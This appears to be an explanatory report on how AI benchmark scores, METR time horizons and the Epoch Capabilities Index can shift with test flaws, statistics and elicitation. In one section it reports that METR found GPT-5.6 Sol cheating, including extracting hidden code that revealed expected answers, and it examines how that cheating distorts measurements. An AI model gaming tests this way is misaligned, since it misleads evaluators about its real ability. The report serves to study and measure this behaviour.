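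Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. Their results are therefore good evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but much weaker evidence that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, with the saturated share rising from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that combined many benchmark properties. Larger tests were less saturated. Part of this link is built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a larger R for the same gap in scores. The link still matters in practice, because a larger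 test can detect smaller differences.

Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though the comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result is plausible, since a better model can still work out answers that secrecy keeps it from memorizing.

The level at which scores flatten also varies by type of task. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the same index to benchmarks grouped by subject. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores near 100%. Nearly all the writing benchmarks were highly saturated too, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that a prompt for a story leaves the best answer partly open, so no model can reliably produce what the grader wants. Some of the missing information, such as the reader's preferences, could be added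 to the prompt, but the rest is a matter of taste and has no fixed value.

The writing scores could instead reflect stagnation, because today's top models may share a weakness. Distinguishing missing information from taste is still useful for coding benchmarks, where a task can omit a detail that its hidden tests require.

### The effective ceiling of a flawed test

An effective ceiling is the highest score that a correct solver can reach, given the test's broken items. Suppose that a share b of the items always reject correct work. The ceiling is C = 1 − b. If q is the model's pass rate on the sound items, its observed score s is C·q. Dividing the score by the ceiling recovers q, and the log-odds of q are:

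ln(s / (C − s))

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 82. The other 362 cannot lower the ceiling much, because OpenAI's o3 model passed them consistently. If no honest solver can pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest honest score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

This changes the apparent slowdown:

| | Start | Six months later | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
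| Raw score | 74.9% | 80.9% | 0.35 |
| Score as a share of the 83.6% ceiling | 89.6% | 96.8% | 1.25 |

The failure rate on sound tasks fell by more than two-thirds, from 10.4% to 3.2%. On this reading, progress was more than three times as fast as the raw log-odds suggest.

The result is sensitive to the ceiling estimate because C − s is small when a score is close to the ceiling. The gain would be 0.58 with a ceiling of 90% and 1.94 with a ceiling of 82%. The figure of 1.25 therefore doesn't mean much unless the audit is accurate to within a few tasks.

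Scores above 83.6% would show a problem with the assumption. Either models have seen the answers, or they have guessed what the hidden tests require, or reviewers rejected some tasks that an honest solver can pass. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares the model with others, lists a best score of 83%. OraCore's *18 AI benchmarks now rank GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini* cites a score of 83.5%, plus or minus 1.7 points, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, taken from the aggregator LM Council. Both scores are close to the ceiling. Developers' own scores can be well above Epoch's, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, so scores above the ceiling may well exist.

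However, the assumption already fails without them, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 near-impossible tasks. If those 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, a model that passed them and every sound task would score 89.8%. A model that scores 83% may therefore still have solvable tasks left. It could have passed the 31 flawed tasks and 384 of the 418 sound ones, and failed the other 34 sound tasks.

The same arithmetic changes the estimate for GPT-5.2. Epoch gives it 74%, or 370 tasks. Dividing by the ceiling of 418 tasks suggests it can solve 88.5% of the sound tasks. But if 31 of its passes were on flawed tasks, it solved only 339 of the 418 sound ones, or 81%. The 81% is only an illustration, because OpenAI's runs and Epoch's may not have solved the same tasks, but it shows that rescaling a contaminated benchmark can overstate a model's ability.

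### Flaws that accept wrong work

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its coding tasks are longer and more realistic, and 731 of them are public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

SWE-bench Verified gained about 1 point a month, while the other coding benchmark gained about 7. In raw log-odds, the gains are 0.06 and 0.32 a month, still a ratio of more than five. Rescaling SWE-bench Verified to its ceiling raises its gain to 0.21 a month and lowers the ratio to about 1.6. Broken tasks and the flattening of the curve near the ceiling could therefore explain most of the difference, although the two periods may not match and the rescaled figure is fragile.

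OpenAI began its audit of SWE-Bench Pro by running an automated filter on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. The filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

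If no model could pass a broken task, the ceiling would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. A score of 80.3% is above both, so this simple formula fails here. That score represents 587 passes, of which at least 56 must be on tasks that the agents' review called broken, and at least 105 on tasks that the engineers called broken.

One reason is that some flaws let wrong work pass. OpenAI sorted the problems into four groups. Two of them, overly strict tests and prompts that leave out requirements, are the main flaws of SWE-bench Verified. The third is misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behavior. These three mostly make correct work fail. The fourth is low-coverage tests, which check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, while the engineers chose that label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark.

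A fuller formula separates the two effects:

score = (1 − u − w)·q + u·g + w·h

Here u is the share of tasks that reject correct work, and g is the chance that a model passes one anyway. Similarly, w is the share of low-coverage tasks, which accept incomplete work, and h is the chance that a model passes one. A model that correctly solves every sound and low-coverage task can score 1 − u·(1 − g).

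If the low-coverage tasks are not counted as broken and g is set to zero, the ceiling becomes about 77% on the agents' figures and 75% on the engineers'. The best score is still higher than both. Models must therefore have passed at least 15 to 20% of the tasks whose flaws should have stopped them, unless the reviewers misjudged those tasks.

Models could do so by guessing a function name from the project's habits, or by remembering the original change. Memory is a less likely explanation here than on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI's earlier tests for recall found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The audit may also have missed many low-coverage tests, because an incomplete fix that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The engineers found more than twice as many such tests as the agents did.

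Both kinds of flaw make progress look slower. Tasks that reject correct work lower a strong model's score more than a weak model's, because the strong model would have passed more of them. Tasks that accept incomplete work raise a weak model's score more. Suppose 24% of tasks reject correct work and no model passes them (u = 0.24, g = 0), while 9% accept incomplete work and every model passes them (w = 0.09, h = 1). A model that improves from 20% to 90% on the sound tasks then goes from about 22% to 69% on the whole benchmark, a gain of 47 points instead of 70. The flaws could have exaggerated the rise on SWE-Bench Pro only if models became much better at passing flawed tasks without doing them properly. The audit does not report how the pass rates on flawed tasks, g and h, changed over the eight months.

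### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of them hard enough to take a specialist hours or days. Tiers 1 to 3 form the base set, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review the share was higher. On 12 June Epoch released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the details:

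| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores went up, while their ranking stayed similar. The effective ceiling predicts both results. If a wrong answer key rejects every correct solution to its problem, each model's score is its true pass rate multiplied by the same number, so the order stays the same and the strongest models lose the most points.

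An earlier correction shows the mechanism in individual problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch found a faulty grader on one Tier 4 problem in January 2026. The fix raised the scores of only five model configurations, all versions of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 Pro, because only they had solved the problem. Epoch also found a wording mistake in a public problem. Its grader had been marking several models wrong for correctly answering the question as written.

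The new version allows a rough test of the ceiling formula. Counting every corrected or removed problem as impossible to pass, the old ceiling was 57.3% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4. Dividing a model's old score by the ceiling should then predict its score on the corrected set:

| Model | Old score | Predicted new score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Tier 4 | 17% | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 57% | about 75% |
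| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 91% | 87.7% |

The old score for GPT-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and its new score comes from Epoch's page on the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the old score for GPT-5.5 Pro. The new score for GPT-5.5 is in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The remaining two figures are second-hand and come from a consultancy's blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

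Two of the three predictions are within 5 points. The third is 18 points too low, but Tier 4 has so few problems that the miss could be due to chance. The old score has a standard error of about 7 points, which rises to about 11 when the score is divided by the ceiling. The new score also has a standard error of about 7, so the gap between prediction and result has a standard error of about 13 points. The testers may also have used different settings for the old and new scores. A better test would grade one set of saved answers with both answer keys, at least for the problems whose wording did not change.

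Before the correction, some FrontierMath problems had wrong expected answers, so a correct solution could not earn credit. The unsolved share of the benchmark still looked like a limit of the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an earlier newsletter titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June. Epoch's listing now has a best score of 100% on Tier 4, which leaves no room for that tier to register further gains.

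### Remedies and their costs

Harder questions restore room for improvement when a benchmark reaches its ceiling, but they are expensive to write and difficult to check. Digital Applied reports that early human reviews suggested errors in about 5% of FrontierMath problems, far below the 42% that Epoch eventually addressed. Very hard sets also tend to be small, which makes their scores noisy. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in a web app and six on Epoch's own scaffold, for a total of eight different problems. Models can also use up the new room quickly, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro.

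Correcting the existing questions keeps the test's subject the same, but old and new scores aren't comparable until someone rescores the old models. The work required depends on where the fault lies. For the faulty grader in January, Epoch could regrade answers it had already saved. For another Tier 4 problem, the question itself was faulty, so Epoch had to run the models again, which it did only for those that had scored above 10% on the tier.

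Correcting a benchmark can introduce bias. Reviewers who audit only the tasks a model often fails, as OpenAI did on SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find tests that reject correct work, and fixing those tests can only raise scores. To find tests that accept incorrect work, they would also have to check a sample of the solutions that passed.

Converting scores to log-odds is easy and works on old results, but it adds no information. If the best score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions rises from 95% to 97%, the gain is 2 points with a standard error of about 2. In log-odds, the gain is 0.53 with a standard error of about 0.53, because the conversion stretches the gain and the noise equally. At 97%, only six wrong answers remain, so a few faulty questions could change the result completely. At 100%, as on FrontierMath Tier 4, the log-odds are infinite.

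Dropping a saturated test avoids these problems, but it ends the test's record of scores and may remove a useful way to separate weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that if a test is valid and sound, top models that reach its ceiling may simply have mastered the task. An analyst who keeps replacing benchmarks whose scores have flattened with ones whose scores are still rising will always see rapid progress, even if ability is growing more slowly than before. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark before anyone uses it.

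## Fitted measures: how time horizons and composite indices change with the statistics

As scores on ordinary benchmarks level off, people rely more on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each is a parameter of a statistical model, which analysts estimate by fitting a curve to test results, rather than a simple count of right answers. If they change the curve, the number changes even though the test results stay the same. On 3 March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

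### From passes and failures to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon with a set of 170 tasks. The next version of the set had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it and timing them. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (for two times, the square root of their product), which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

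The AI model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, while h and β describe the AI model. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives related tasks less weight, so a family of 16 related tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

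This is the logistic curve from educational testing again, with log h as the solver's ability and log t as the question's difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through 80% where β(log h − log t) = log 4, which gives:

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% and 80% horizons can therefore move in opposite directions. Compare two models:

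| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon (h) | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| Slope (β) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 80% horizon | 71 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Predicted success, 1-minute task | 98% | 99.7% |
| Predicted success, 2-hour task | 75% | 81% |
| Predicted success, 24-hour task | 40% | 28% |

B's 50% horizon is a quarter shorter than A's, but its 80% horizon is about three-quarters longer. B is more likely than A to succeed at any task shorter than about five and a half hours, and less likely at any longer one. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR warns that its 20%, 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it cannot describe the top and bottom separately, and doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

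The curve also smooths over large differences between tasks of similar length. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A different selection of tasks from the same range could easily have given a different horizon.

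### How failures on easy tasks can raise a horizon

An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 produced results like those of the two models in the table. METR took the model's real results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

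The cause is that the fitting procedure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Each failure adds −ln(q) to the curve's loss, where q is the chance of failure that the curve predicted. On a one-minute task, model A's curve predicts failure about 2% of the time, so a failure adds about 4. Model B's steeper curve predicts it about 0.25% of the time, so the same failure adds about 6. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore make a shallow curve fit better, and a shallow curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. After METR removed those failures, the steep curve fitted better.

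Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this experiment. Its horizon was also the closest to the upper end of METR's task set, which contains no tasks longer than 30 hours. When a model has a one-hour horizon, the set includes plenty of shorter and longer tasks, and the results on those tasks determine where success drops to 50%. Few tasks are longer than 12 hours, so the estimate of a 12-hour horizon depends mostly on the slope of the fitted curve, which short tasks help to set.

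### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

METR's procedure had penalized steep slopes. This is a form of regularization, which statisticians use to keep a small amount of data from producing extreme estimates. The procedure maximized 10 times the fit minus β², where β is the slope, rather than the fit alone, which made all the curves slightly too shallow.

The effect on the 50% horizon depended on the model's strength. At any slope, the best-fitting curve predicts the same weighted total of successes as the model achieved, so flattening the curve tilts it around the middle of the data, lowering predicted success on short tasks and raising it on long ones. The 50% horizon came out too high for strong models, which reach 50% among the long tasks, and tended to come out too low for weak models, which reach it among the short ones. The 80% horizons were generally too low for all models.

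The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The vintage of a figure (the dated edition of the data it comes from) therefore matters. An analyst who compares a model's February horizon with a newer model's April horizon could understate the progress between them by up to a fifth.

### Other curves, and errors in the human times

METR then looked for other modeling choices that might have similar effects. It tried curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, curves with one slope for all models, and methods with almost no assumptions about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them gave a lower 50% horizon than the published one.

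METR compared the methods by removing one family of tasks at a time, refitting each curve and predicting the missing results. The method that used one slope for all models predicted best. METR's figures imply that it would give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with the published 11 hours 59 minutes. With a shared slope, the 50% and 80% horizons always change by the same percentage. Because this method predicted best, much of the difference in slope between models may be noise, which is a reason to doubt divergences between a model's two horizons.

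Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

METR tried two corrections. The simpler one treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but anyone can add more. METR made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, recalculated the horizons and fitted this curve:

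horizon with added noise / published horizon = e^(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, where 1 means adding as much noise as the data already contain, and k is how strongly the noise inflates the horizon. Setting λ to −1 estimates the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. The uncertainty is large, because the increase in the horizon ranged from 0 to 150% across individual noisy copies. METR says it cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

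These reductions can't simply be added together, because the choice of curve and the noise seem to account for much of the same inflation. The shared-slope curve's estimate was already about 30% below the published value, and the noise correction lowered it by only another 6%. After the correction, four methods still gave a 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 on the full task set, and their estimates all fell between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

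METR thinks most reasonable alternatives stay within its wide confidence intervals. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even with the noise correction and only METR's private tasks, the horizon is a little over 5 hours. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

That is reassuring about a single model's horizon, but less so about a trend. The intervals describe how much a horizon might vary with a different draw of tasks. A poor choice of curve tends to shift the horizons of all the strongest models in the same direction and leave those of weaker models unchanged. Every model's horizon could therefore stay within its interval while the estimated growth from old to new models was too high.

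### A new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its task set with version 1.1. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks, added 73 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on or scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had actual human times for only five of those 31. It recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

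| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' time horizons fell in version 1.1, while newer models' rose. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4 (1106) in version 1.0 and 59 times in version 1.1, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different quantities.

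All but one of the new values in the table are within the old confidence intervals, and the exception, GPT-4 (1106), is just below its interval. But those intervals include the variation expected from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and the new set keeps 155 of the old tasks, some in changed form. With so much overlap, a shift can be meaningful even if it stays inside the interval.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the new software and the new tasks, it carried out a bridge run, which applies the old and new versions of a measure to the same models. With the old software, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old tasks and 116 on the new ones. Switching to the new software raised the horizon on the new tasks to 119 minutes but lowered it on the old tasks to 78. The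 effect that a bridge run attributes to each change can therefore depend on the order of the changes, and part of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

The larger task set narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But models soon neared the limit of what the new set could measure, too. METR's February 2026 progress report described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

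In November 2026 METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make the upper end of the curve more precise if their estimated human times are accurate. They also change the mix of work again, so horizons from before and after the update are comparable only for models that METR has measured on both versions of the task set.

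### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can change a horizon even more than the choice of curve. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. From the same set of runs, METR calculated three horizons:

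| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its behavior are the same in each row. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating works only if the remaining attempts are typical, and here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

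METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be correct, but because it relies on those scores and the trend, it isn't independent evidence for either.

The usual rule of counting every attempt that involves cheating as a failure can also distort comparisons over time. If newer models cheat more often, the rule lowers their measured time horizons while their scores on other tests keep rising. That could look like a slowdown in their ability to do long tasks.

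### What outside critics dispute

Some critics object to the human times themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who did them were a very small, biased sample. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it paid. It says consistency mattered most, because the horizon's growth is a more important result than any one model's value.

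The formula supports that reply if the percentage error is the same for every task. If every human time is 1.5 times too long, every horizon is also 1.5 times too long, and the ratio between any two models stays the same. If the percentage error grows with task length, those ratios change. In its note, METR credits staff member Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If the estimates for those tasks are too high, METR has overstated recent growth.

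ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested some of these errors. METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short for a typical professional, and METR would have understated growth.

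METR had already explained that it leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Correcting for the omitted attempts would raise horizons, while METR's correction for noise would lower them, so applying only one could make the result less accurate.

Another objection is that METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new horizons also better predicted results that Fithian had held back.

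If Fithian is right, a steady improvement in ability would make the time horizon rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly. An index without that flat stretch would not show this change of pace. Lee gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, so the change of pace affects comparisons that begin with GPT-4-era models. It matters much less for comparisons among the latest models, which are all well past 30 minutes.

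### How the ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

The ECI has to compare models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index combines 41 benchmarks by using the models that have taken more than one of them. If several models score much lower on benchmark Q than on benchmark P, Q is probably harder, and a model that has taken only Q deserves more credit for the same score than one that has taken only P.

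Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian modeling, which gives a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that nothing in the method assumes the index will rise steadily, which makes the steady rise more informative.

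A benchmark that a model has nearly mastered contributes little to the model's ECI. Under Epoch's assumptions about noise, a single score near 99% leaves about five times as much uncertainty about capability as a score near 50% on the same benchmark. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. As older benchmarks saturate, the ECI scores of the strongest models depend on a few hard tests and become less certain, much as METR's time horizons do near the end of its task set.

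The formula determines only the relative positions of the models, so Epoch also has to choose a scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C_S and C_G are the capabilities of those two models before scaling, any other model's index is:

ECI = 130 + 20·(C − C_S) / (C_G − C_S)

### Why old models get new scores

OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's data and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new models and new benchmark results can change a model's score even when its own data have not changed, because all the scores are calculated together.

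New results can change an old model's estimated capability through the benchmarks it took. Suppose an old model scored 30% on benchmark P, which has a slope of 0.1. Its estimated capability is then the difficulty of P plus ln(0.3/0.7)/0.1, or 8.5 points below the difficulty. Epoch later adds benchmark Q, and its results raise the capability estimates of several newer models. Those models also took P, so their scores on P now suggest that P is harder than Epoch had estimated. If P's estimated difficulty rises by 2 points and the old model took no other benchmark, the model's estimated capability also rises by 2. If P is one of five equally informative benchmarks the old model took, the model's estimate rises by about 0.4, the same as the change for o1.

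The scale can also shift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed at 130 and 150, so new evidence about either of them changes every other model's score. If their unscaled capabilities turn out to be 3% closer together, every distance from 130 grows by about 3%. That alone would move a model from 142.3 to 142.7, and one at 165 to about 166.1. Scores far above GPT-5's therefore change more than scores between the two fixed points. Epoch says it may also change the fixed points themselves, in which case raw values from before and after the change could not be compared.

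### How large the revisions are against the trend

At the ECI's trend of 14 points a year, o1's shift of 0.4 points equals about ten days of progress. If only one end of a one-year comparison moved by that much, a gain of 14 points would become 13.6 or 14.4. Over three months, the expected gain is 3.5 points, and the same shift would change it by 11%. The shift could also reverse the order of two models less than 0.4 points apart.

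We can put METR's revisions on the same scale. Epoch notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The relation may have changed since, so these conversions are only approximate:

| Revision | Change in reading | In ECI points | In progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI of o1, later edition | +0.4 points | 0.4 | 10 days |
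| Regularization fix, largest effect on recent models | −20% | 1.6 | 6 weeks |
| Noise correction, Opus 4.6 | −36% | 3.2 | 12 weeks |
| New task set, GPT-5 | +55% | 3.2 | 12 weeks |
| New task set, GPT-4 (1106) | −57% | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Cheating counted as success instead of failure, GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 24 times higher | at least 23 | over a year and a half |

The regularization fix and a small change in the ECI could fully explain a divergence of 2 ECI points over a few months, but not one of 10 points. A different rule for handling cheating could produce a 10-point divergence.

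A revision's effect on the trend depends on its direction as well as its size. If a new edition raises every model's score by the same amount, the trend doesn't change. If it raises the newest models' scores by 0.4 points and lowers those from a year earlier by 0.4, the year's gain goes from 14 points to 14.8. METR's new task set had a much larger effect of this kind. Combining old models' scores from one edition with new models' scores from another can create the same error, even when each edition is sound.

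Analysts can often check these effects without retesting any models, by applying the old and new calculations to the same results and seeing how much of a gap remains. METR publishes its data and analysis code, and Epoch publishes the code for the ECI. Finding the same numbers on a second website doesn't check the calculations. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for instance, takes its values directly from METR, so any error in METR's calculations appears there too.

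## Elicitation: scaffolds, budgets and test conditions

Two testers can give the same model the same questions, with the same answer key and statistics, and still get different scores because their elicitation differs. Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance, from the wording of the prompt to the number of attempts. If only one of two indicators benefits from better elicitation, the two diverge.

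### Prompts, sampling settings and attempts

Even a multiple-choice test can be run in several ways. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompt wordings and three default temperatures. It then tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with a range of prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. Prompts had larger effects on older models, and prompts still matter on agent benchmarks, where a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps.

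The number of attempts affects the score if the tester counts only the best one. A model that passes a task on 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Averaging the five attempts leaves the expected score at 30% and reduces the noise, which can be considerable on agent benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

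### Scaffolds, tools and connections

On agent benchmarks, the scaffold usually matters much more than the prompt. Epoch found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in the six months before February 2026. At that rate, the gain from a new scaffold could be mistaken for about a year of progress.

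The programming interface (API) through which a scaffold reaches the model can also change the result. Many testers use an older OpenAI format that almost every company supports, but it does not always include a model's newest features. Two companies have reported the effect on their own products. Epoch cites OpenAI's report that its newer Responses API improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test in which the model helps a simulated customer.

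In Tau-bench, a second model plays the customer, and other tests use a second model to grade answers. Replacing either one can change the scores. Changing how the scorer treats cheating can also change them, and it produced three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Providers, machines and internet access

Open models add another source of variation because many companies host them. To measure its effect, Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. It tried each question up to three times when an error occurred, and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers. If a share e of the answers never arrives and the model would have answered a share p correctly, the score becomes:

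observed score = (1 − e)·p

A model that should score 80% gets 72% if one answer in ten fails to arrive and is marked wrong. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short. Amazon Bedrock never received the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch resolves such errors before it reports scores on its public benchmark pages, except in extreme cases, so they don't normally count as failures.

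Providers did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. A new model's first independent scores may therefore be too low and then rise as providers fix their bugs, even if the developer never updates the model.

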